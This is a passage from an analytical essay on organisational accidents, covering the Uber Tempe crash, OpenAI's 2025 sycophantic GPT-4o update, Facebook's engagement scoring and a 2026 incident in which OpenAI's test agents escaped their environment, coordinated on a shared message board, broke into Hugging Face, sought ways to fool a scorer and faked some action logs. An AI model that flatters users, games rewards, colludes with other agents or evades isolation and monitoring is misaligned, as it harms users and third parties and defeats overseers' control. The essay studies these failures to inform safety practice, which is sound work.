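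The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument only in part. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to understand the reactor, whereas Uber's operator was breaking a rule she knew and could have stopped the car by pressing a pedal. It seems right to hold her partly responsible, and punishing her might make other operators more careful. But Elish's account explains well how responsibility was divided. Uber had given one person a task that decades of research had shown people do badly, removed the colleague who might have helped her, and rarely checked how she was doing. Its managers had more time to make these choices than she had to react to Herzberg, yet only the operator faced a criminal charge.

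To prevent another crash, it is more useful to ask which changes would still work with an inattentive person in the seat. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and limited the speed to 25 mph. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber made these changes almost two years before the grand jury charged the operator.

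## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the AI model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them when honest judgement would serve them better. By OpenAI's account, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Like Uber, which had relied on a person to correct its software, OpenAI depended on human judgement. It used people's approval to learn which answers were good, and that approval probably contributed to the problem.

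### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI published a brief explanation on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a much fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The second describes how the company updates a model. Engineers first train it on good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

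The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately. They were meant to make better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may press it because an answer is right or merely because it is pleasant.

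OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company thought users' ratings had probably added to the shift, and that memory sometimes made it worse. It published no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

### The checks before release

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
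|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious users; also questions about suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

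None of these checks measured flattery. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned any of this into a test that a new version had to pass. Outside the company, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

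The trial with users was less independent than it looked, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If flattery could raise the score in training, it could do so in the trial too. This was a common-cause failure, like that of the three command posts that all took their data from NORAD's computers.

Some expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a vague impression. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". The testers had given their managers a much less specific warning than the Thiokol engineers, who had also lost an argument to people who wanted numbers but could name the part that would fail.

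OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. Complaints about the model's tone followed (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). On Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", which suggests that the problem began before this update. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

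### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. People now use "Goodhart's law" more broadly to mean that a measure standing in for a goal loses its value once someone optimises it. The measure may have been a good guide within the range people had observed, but optimising it can push the system out of that range.

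Suppose a chatbot's warmth *w* ranges from 0 to 10. Its real value to users is 10*w* − *w*², and the rating they give it is 10*w* − ½*w*². As warmth rises from 0 to 5, value rises to 25 and the rating to 37.5, so anyone who looked at data from this range would conclude that the rating rises with value. As warmth rises from 5 to 10, the rating keeps rising, to 50, but value falls to 0.

If the company trains on a mixture of ratings, with weight *a*, and a signal that tracks real value perfectly, with weight 1 − *a*, the training settles at a warmth of 10 ÷ (2 − *a*).

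| Weight on ratings | Warmth | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 24.7 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 23.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 |

The first step causes almost no loss, while the step from 0.4 to 0.8 causes a loss of more than nine points. The numbers are invented, but they show how several changes could each pass a test on its own and still do harm together, which is what OpenAI thought had happened.

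Another weakness of ratings is that the model can influence the people who give them. A flattered user may rate the next answer more highly, much as a public forecast can change the event it predicts.

### Facebook's points for friendship

Facebook had run into a similar problem seven years earlier. In January 2018 it changed how it ranked posts in its news feed. Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed* that the aim was to make the feed more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation. Company head Mark Zuckerberg told his product teams to pursue "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content, according to Fortune (2018). Facebook also had a commercial reason, because people had been liking, sharing and commenting less in 2017, according to internal documents described by Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

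Nobody can observe meaning directly, so Facebook counted points as a proxy for it. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of contact they valued, and built the first version in just over a month.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, including "angry", or a reshare without comment | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
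| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook began giving an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like in 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. A comment could count as significant with only about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

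The multiplier favoured friends, but the points for comments could outweigh it. A significant comment from one stranger to another earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, more than a friend's like or emoji could earn. An argument between strangers with a dozen such comments earned 108 points, slightly more than a hundred likes from close friends, assuming those likes counted in full.

In November 2018 a Facebook researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed and other large publishers got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and warned that some publishers would exploit this. According to an internal note from April 2019, several European political parties blamed the new ranking for making politics worse. One Polish party's social-media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Another report that year, quoted by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the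 change had boosted articles on abortion, religion and guns.

This evidence has weaknesses. Parties may like to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and angry comments might attract clicks under any ranking. Facebook also said that the new formula was no "sea change", since it had counted likes and comments before. But by its own figures, the change had raised daily use, revenue and time spent on the feed during 2018, which gave the company a reason to delay fixing it. Facebook cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and then planned to cut it to zero around October 2020, nearly three years after the launch. When staff were choosing between 0 and 0.5, they asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

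### How flattery affects judgement

A weekend of complaints showed that many users disliked the April update, but not whether it had harmed them. Researchers have since tested flattering chatbots in controlled experiments, though not that version of GPT-4o.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half were given a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour, and the rest were given one that disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. In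 a related experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI made no detectable difference to its effect on their judgement.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the gap may exist because criticism made people humbler. They also measured only people's intentions after one conversation and did not track what they later did.

A larger experiment found the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30 that included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, people moved away from their leanings. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite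 directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with no adviser. A chatbot that mostly agrees may still mention something the person had overlooked. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter more, the benefit shrank until people's choices were not detectably different from those made without a chat. In both experiments, more flattery meant worse advice, but an ordinary amount did not make the advice useless. A chatbot also has more facts to offer about an investment puzzle than about a quarrel of which it has heard only one side.

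### Dependence over several weeks

Researchers can learn little about dependence from single conversations. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The gap between how inclined people were to ask the AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family was 0.37 points out of seven smaller with a flattering chatbot than with a neutral one. People with the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied with real social contact, at 5.51 against 5.70. These effects are small, and people did not spend less time with others.

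Warmth also seems to create attachment, though it is not quite the same as flattery. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the inner workings of an open model to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotion and talking about itself. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. At first people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Meanwhile, they grew sadder about ending the conversations. The month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

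People liked the friendly model less over time but found it harder to leave. Kirk and colleagues concluded that short-term ratings like those companies train on overestimate how much users will later approve of such behaviour. This fits OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The evidence that AI companionship is habit-forming is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

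### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Users showed this kind of attachment after 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many protested. Some had built their work around the old model, and others wrote as though they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman admitted that withdrawing models without warning had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o.

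In April users had complained that GPT-4o was too eager to please, and in August users, perhaps some of the same ones, complained that its successor was cold. They missed a different version from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, so a test for excessive flattery would not have predicted the protest. Users of Replika, a companion app, had already reported intense feelings of loss when its maker abruptly changed the product, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026). In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, too, most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and it happened even with the cold versions of the model.

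On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could be several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates how many people had once been attached to the model, because by then users had to pay for it and select it manually. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

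### Was it an ordinary testing gap?

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, and one can see the whole affair that way. A test was missing, a fault got through, and engineers restored the old version in about a day. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more flattery in newer ones.

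As a description of the April release, this is largely right. OpenAI could have run the missing test with little effort. The pressure to please users, which made the test necessary, is harder to remove. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) examined GPT-5.4-mini, a later and smaller OpenAI model. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was about 60% by default and 82% when its instructions put accuracy before agreement, so a few lines of text removed much of the problem. But Naveed and Fain also randomly assigned about 400 people to the default version, the accurate one or one of two openly flattering ones, and the accurate version got lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the default. Each version had only about 50 users in each of the two studies, so the ratings are rough, and ChatGPT's own instructions may make it behave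 differently.

Users' demand for flattery has a limit. Users in Naveed and Fain's study did not rate the openly flattering versions above the default, and participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study enjoyed extra flattery less. Yet when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55% chose to keep using the flattering one. A company that follows its users' preferences would probably not repeat the April update, but it would have little reason to remove the milder flattery that remains.

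OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should be a better measure than a thumbs-up, provided the company asks people what they think after some weeks of use. If it instead counts how often they come back, it may reward attachment, which grew in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues even as people enjoyed the conversations less.

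## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

In 2025 OpenAI had rewarded a model for pleasing its users, and the model flattered them. In July 2026 OpenAI found that it had again rewarded behaviour it did not want, and this time the harm reached another company. It was giving a cybersecurity test to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and work through many steps with little human direction. Although nobody had told them to attack anyone, the agents escaped their isolated environment through a shared software service and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in, but the work had continued or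 restarted each time.

### Three warnings in six weeks

The shared service supplied agents with software packages to install. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it could not get, and left a note in the service asking other agents for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, so the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service.

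| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who knew | Why it did not stop the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and agents were reaching the internet | An internal team | The leaders of the July response did not learn of the board |
| 27 June | Alert about suspicious network activity | On-call staff, who traced it to the test and the board | They advised that stopping was unnecessary |
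| 4 to 7 July | The service failed, and there were signs that agents had taken control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | The leaders saw a damaged service and repaired it |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent | The public | Nobody had yet connected it with OpenAI |
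| 19 and 20 July | Alert about an attack on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff | They stopped the tests |

OpenAI has not named the team that noticed the message board in May, or said whom that team told. By OpenAI's account, the on-call staff worked out on 27 June that agents were using the service both to exchange messages and to move through the network, so they had the most important facts two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI gave no reason for the staff's advice. Suspicious network activity may have looked normal in a test of hacking skill, but this is a guess. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, omits the 27 June alert from its timeline of 16 events.

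Eight days later, the leaders responding to the outage did not know about the board, although their own on-call staff had identified it. They cut off the agents' shared login, blocked the route that the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. Within about a day agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new board. After its false alarms, NORAD had separated testing from live warning by moving its tests to another building. OpenAI repaired the faults it knew about but did not make a similar separation.

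According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face also missed a signal, because its security software linked the first signs of the attack but rated the alert too low to call anyone in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had told the police but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

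OpenAI learned on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, that its own agents were responsible. It found out largely because the agents had attacked OpenAI as well. While investigating that attack, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found traces of OpenAI's software service in its own records.

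### How separate agents came to work together

OpenAI had put each agent in its own isolated environment, but all of them could use the package service, many with the same login. The agents could leave the first notes without breaking into anything. Engineers had correctly thought of the service as a safer source of software than the open internet, but nobody seems to have regarded it as a link between agents.

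At OpenAI's invitation, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, although OpenAI had meant to keep them all apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of the work.

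A calculation with invented numbers shows why the separation mattered. Suppose a test has three barriers, and an agent working alone has a 1% chance of getting past each one. Its chance of getting past all three is one in a million (0.01³), and the chance that any of 1,200 separate agents does so is about 1 in 830. If the agents share what they find, a barrier is open to all of them once one has passed it. The chance that a given barrier stops all 1,200 is then about 1 in 170,000 (0.99¹²⁰⁰), so the group will almost certainly get out. This exaggerates the advantage of sharing, because most of the real agents were copies of one model and would tend to fail at the same things, but a test environment that is safe for one agent may still be unsafe for a thousand that can communicate.

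Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The test's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI let some agents work far longer than its commercial products allow, to find the limit of the agents' abilities, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board.

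Wijk and colleagues found that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer, though OpenAI and the press had at first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their marks. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

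Training had encouraged some of this. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later searched its records of a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack. It found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often as the run went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. OpenAI thought the unauthorised communication had grown out of exercises that rewarded agents for cooperating through an approved channel.

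The message board existed while OpenAI was training this model, so the missed warning in May may have given the model practice as well as leaving a weakness in place. OpenAI wrote that these rewards "may have contributed", but it published no comparison with a model trained without them.

### Competing explanations

OpenAI's technical report attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. This explanation resembles Perrow's and is a fair description of the first few weeks. A package service, a hard test and a cooperative model are each fairly harmless alone. The agents also exploited flaws in the package service that its makers had not known about. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that the test environment, the service and another company's live systems were more tightly coupled than anyone had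 allowed for.

By the end of June, however, the interaction was no longer unexpected, because on-call staff had seen it. OpenAI later found that agents doing unrelated work had also used leaked credentials to create files on Hugging Face itself on 26 May, although it found no connection with the July attack. Nobody could have predicted the date or exact route of the break-in, but on 7 July it was reasonable to predict that agents might get out through this service again.

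An experiment published in November 2026 also makes the first step look less rare. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes a group of agents, half of which had a task they could not finish. The stuck agents asked for help on a board that nobody had assigned to them. The experiment did not reproduce the attack, and its designers knew what to look for, but it suggests that agents can improvise communication when they have little more than a blocked task and a place to write.

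A second view is that OpenAI simply failed to respond to warnings. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare the seven weeks between the first note and the outage with Turner's "incubation period", in which signs of a disaster build up without anyone grasping them. OpenAI partly agrees. It conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and changed this to "should have" in its public summary.

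Hindsight can make the alert look more significant than it did at the time, as it can with the memos before Three Mile Island. OpenAI has not said how many alerts its on-call staff handled in June, and if there were hundreds, this one may have looked unremarkable. But it stood out enough that staff investigated it, found the cause and considered stopping the test. Stopping it might not have prevented the break-in, because that would have ended only one run, and OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the same test in July. Someone would also have had to understand that the service connected the agents, and then remove it or keep the tests shut down.

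The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks both explanations miss the main problem. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly "prosaic". An O-ring cannot work around a repair, but these agents rebuilt their board after OpenAI erased it. Many joined the attack after writing that it was outside their task. Of the 533 agents on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% took part. One had written that it should not harm real systems, but carried on after another agent posted "GO". A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

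Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* took the opposite view, that the safeguards had failed and the incident did not show that AI agents were about to take over. Lemieux and Abouzeid also emphasise the controls. They borrow another idea from Merton, that people who have a strong goal and no legitimate way to reach it tend to invent their own, and they argue that whether this does harm depends on the means chosen and the controls in place. Their account does not require a theory of a model's motives. They acknowledge that their evidence is weak, because they examined 18 public incidents and no cases in which agents behaved well, so they could not test whether missing controls were the cause.

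Organisational theory can explain much of the agents' behaviour. The cuttermen on the conventional longwall also did what their pay rewarded and left problems for others. But Wijk and colleagues describe some agents that risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn about the scorer, which score-seeking alone does not predict. A cutterman would hardly have given up his own pay to help strangers on another coal face. Training in cooperation might explain the agents' behaviour, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how it had arisen in training.

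The missed warnings best explain why the break-in was possible in July, but the models' learned behaviour better explains why a repair that might have been enough for an ordinary fault lasted only about a day. The two explanations are compatible, and OpenAI could have acted on the warnings without knowing why its agents behaved as they did.

### OpenAI's remedies and its critics

OpenAI removed the package service from this test environment and began adding separate layers of isolation, so that a single breach would not let an agent out. It also now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning when models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable of the two models in the attack, use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company also promised clearer rules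 on who may stop or restart a run.

The 30-minute rule is the most promising of these changes because it requires OpenAI's on-call staff to have a reason to continue a test. Previously they seem to have needed a reason to stop it, much as Thiokol's engineers had to show that *Challenger* was unsafe to launch. However, the rule applies only if the monitor rates an alert as severe, and people still have to obey it when a pause is expensive.

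OpenAI said its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim is plausible but rather generous, since the company had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. An alert also reached people on 27 June and changed nothing. Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the recorded results of some actions in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, all apparently as small trials. OpenAI said that no such attempt it had seen affected the logs its monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither account makes this clear.

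The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. This training addresses the behaviour more directly, but it relies on the same kind of reward that went wrong before. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

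Outsiders criticised how OpenAI told the story. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called its first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the August report omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Mowshowitz complained that it contained no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. That is a serious gap for anyone studying the incident as an organisational accident, because the report covers the crucial decision on 27 June in one sentence. The Challenger commission,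 by contrast, could question Mulloy and Boisjoly under oath. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The subpoena may produce more evidence of this kind.

The outside investigation could not fill the gap. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received over a thousand transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from their report, and the agreed questions excluded the company's safeguards and its own response. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warned that the model had made errors, that its accounts often took the agents' point of view, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

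## What the cases share, where they differ, and how foreseeable they were

In six of the eight cases, somebody knew at least part of the danger beforehand. Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff knew how the agents were communicating, and engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had described the mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island. "Unforeseen" may therefore be the wrong word for many of these failures, even if nobody could have said when or exactly how they would happen.

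| Case | Did a part break? | How fast did the effect spread? | Who knew of the danger beforehand? | Sense of "unpredictable" | Did the remedy cause new trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes, a relief valve | About two hours until the core was uncovered | Engineers at the manufacturer and at a federal power company | Unheeded | Yes, the new rule for the pumps proved dangerous at another plant |
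| False nuclear alarms, 1979 and 1980 | A chip in June 1980; unclear in November 1979 | Minutes | In 1979, staff who had asked for a test computer; in 1980, apparently nobody | Unheeded, then unimagined | None known |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | Yes, two O-rings | 73 seconds | Engineers and managers at Thiokol and NASA | Unheeded | Not in the joint, but similar decisions preceded the loss of *Columbia* |
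| Music Lab, 2006 | No | Weeks | Nobody could have known | Uncomputable | Does not apply |
| Flash crash, 2010 | No | About five minutes | Apparently nobody | Unimagined | Yes, trading halts kept some prices down in August 2015 |
| Uber test car, 2018 | No | Under six seconds | A manager who had warned about the operators | Unheeded | None known |
| ChatGPT update, 2025 | No | Days | Testers who felt that something was off | Unheeded, but the warning was vague | None known |
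| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | No, but the agents exploited software flaws | Days | OpenAI's on-call staff | Unheeded by July | The repair lasted about a day and erased the agents' messages |

### Patterns and exceptions

Broken parts explain little of what went wrong in these cases. At Three Mile Island and in the false alarm of June 1980, small parts broke that engineers expected to fail occasionally. In most of the later cases, the machinery did roughly what its designers had specified.

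Safety measures contributed to six of the eight failures. Reactor operators cut the emergency cooling to obey a safety rule. NORAD's tests put false attacks on its screens, and NASA's leak test blew holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. Automatic pauses at trading firms removed buyers when they were most needed. Uber delayed its car's braking to prevent false alarms, and OpenAI had chosen the package service because it seemed safer than the open internet. These measures were not necessarily mistakes, because nobody can count the accidents they prevented. But anyone who lists possible failures without considering the safeguards will miss many of them.

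Perrow's idea of tight coupling fits the last stage of these events better than the period before it. *Challenger* broke up little more than a minute after launch, but inspectors had first found a burned O-ring more than four years earlier. Uber's operator had less than six seconds to react, while her managers had several months to reconsider putting only one person in each car. Lack of time can explain why the people at the controls did not stop an accident, but not why their managers had not acted sooner.

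Three cases fit the general argument poorly. The Music Lab's outcomes were unpredictable even though there was no fault or time pressure. The Tempe crash involved an ordinary interaction, a pedestrian crossing a road, although it was harder to spot that the software kept deleting her earlier positions. People caught the errors in the false alarms, so those incidents are as much evidence about recovery as about failure.

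### Were the dangers already known?

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people knew the hazards behind disasters such as Three Mile Island, *Challenger* and Chernobyl well, but failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. It calls it a misconception that these were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. The paper describes six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters, including permanent haste, hostility to bad news, and blaming operators for failures they had little power to prevent.

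One of their best examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test showing that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt the value of the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

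Chernobyl supports the claim less clearly, because Kroll and colleagues use it to make two different points. They write that Soviet leaders were in such a hurry to build reactors that the industry ignored design flaws. They also write that the accident came from unforeseen interactions among parts that were working as designed. Both can be true if people knew that the reactor was hazardous but not how this accident would happen. But such general knowledge would not have told an operator what to avoid that night.

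Sometimes the necessary facts exist, but nobody has put them together. Leveson and colleagues describe how NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as expected. The software shut down the engines too early because the programmers had worked from a requirement that treated this signal as a sign of landing. No single warning described this failure, so it was closer to unimagined than to unheeded.

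Kroll and colleagues illustrate their claim with selected disasters but do not compare them with projects in which nothing went wrong. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how useful it would be to act on warnings. Suppose 10 of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and investigators find an ignored warning in the files of eight. If 80% of the other 990 projects have a similar warning, a manager who stopped every project with one would stop 800 projects to prevent eight disasters. If only 10% of the others have one, the manager would stop 107 to prevent the same eight, which might well be worth it.

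A rough figure of this kind exists for Three Mile Island. The same type of relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants before it failed there, so at most about one failure in 12 led to a melted core. The true share may be much lower, because some harmless failures may not have been counted. Even then, sending every plant a letter would have been justified.

### How hindsight changes the evidence

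People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how clearly the evidence pointed to that ending. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this with students in Israel.

In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, without learning which had happened. Four other groups read the same text with an added final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, and for three of these groups that sentence was false.

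| Outcome of the war | Estimated likelihood, told no outcome | Estimated likelihood, told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students rated the outcome they had been given as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. They also disagreed about which facts had mattered. The text mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. In one class, students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

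Some of this change might be reasonable, because people can learn something about a situation from its outcome. In the second experiment, Fischhoff therefore told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than did students who had not been told. In the third, 94 students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not.

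Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. The bias is probably real, but it may not be equally strong everywhere.

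Documents written before a disaster are better evidence of what people foresaw than what witnesses recall later. Hindsight can make an ambiguous memo look clear, but the memo was still written before the disaster. Hindsight can also change what people remember having thought. Fischhoff describes a related study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

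The claim that people knew is well supported in four of the eight cases: Three Mile Island, the 1979 false alarm, *Challenger* and the Hugging Face break-in. In each, someone had identified the specific weakness in advance and reported it to someone who could act, although for the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders know about the June alert at OpenAI only from the company. The evidence is weaker for the Uber crash and the ChatGPT update, where the warnings were less specific.

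### Gaps in engineering knowledge

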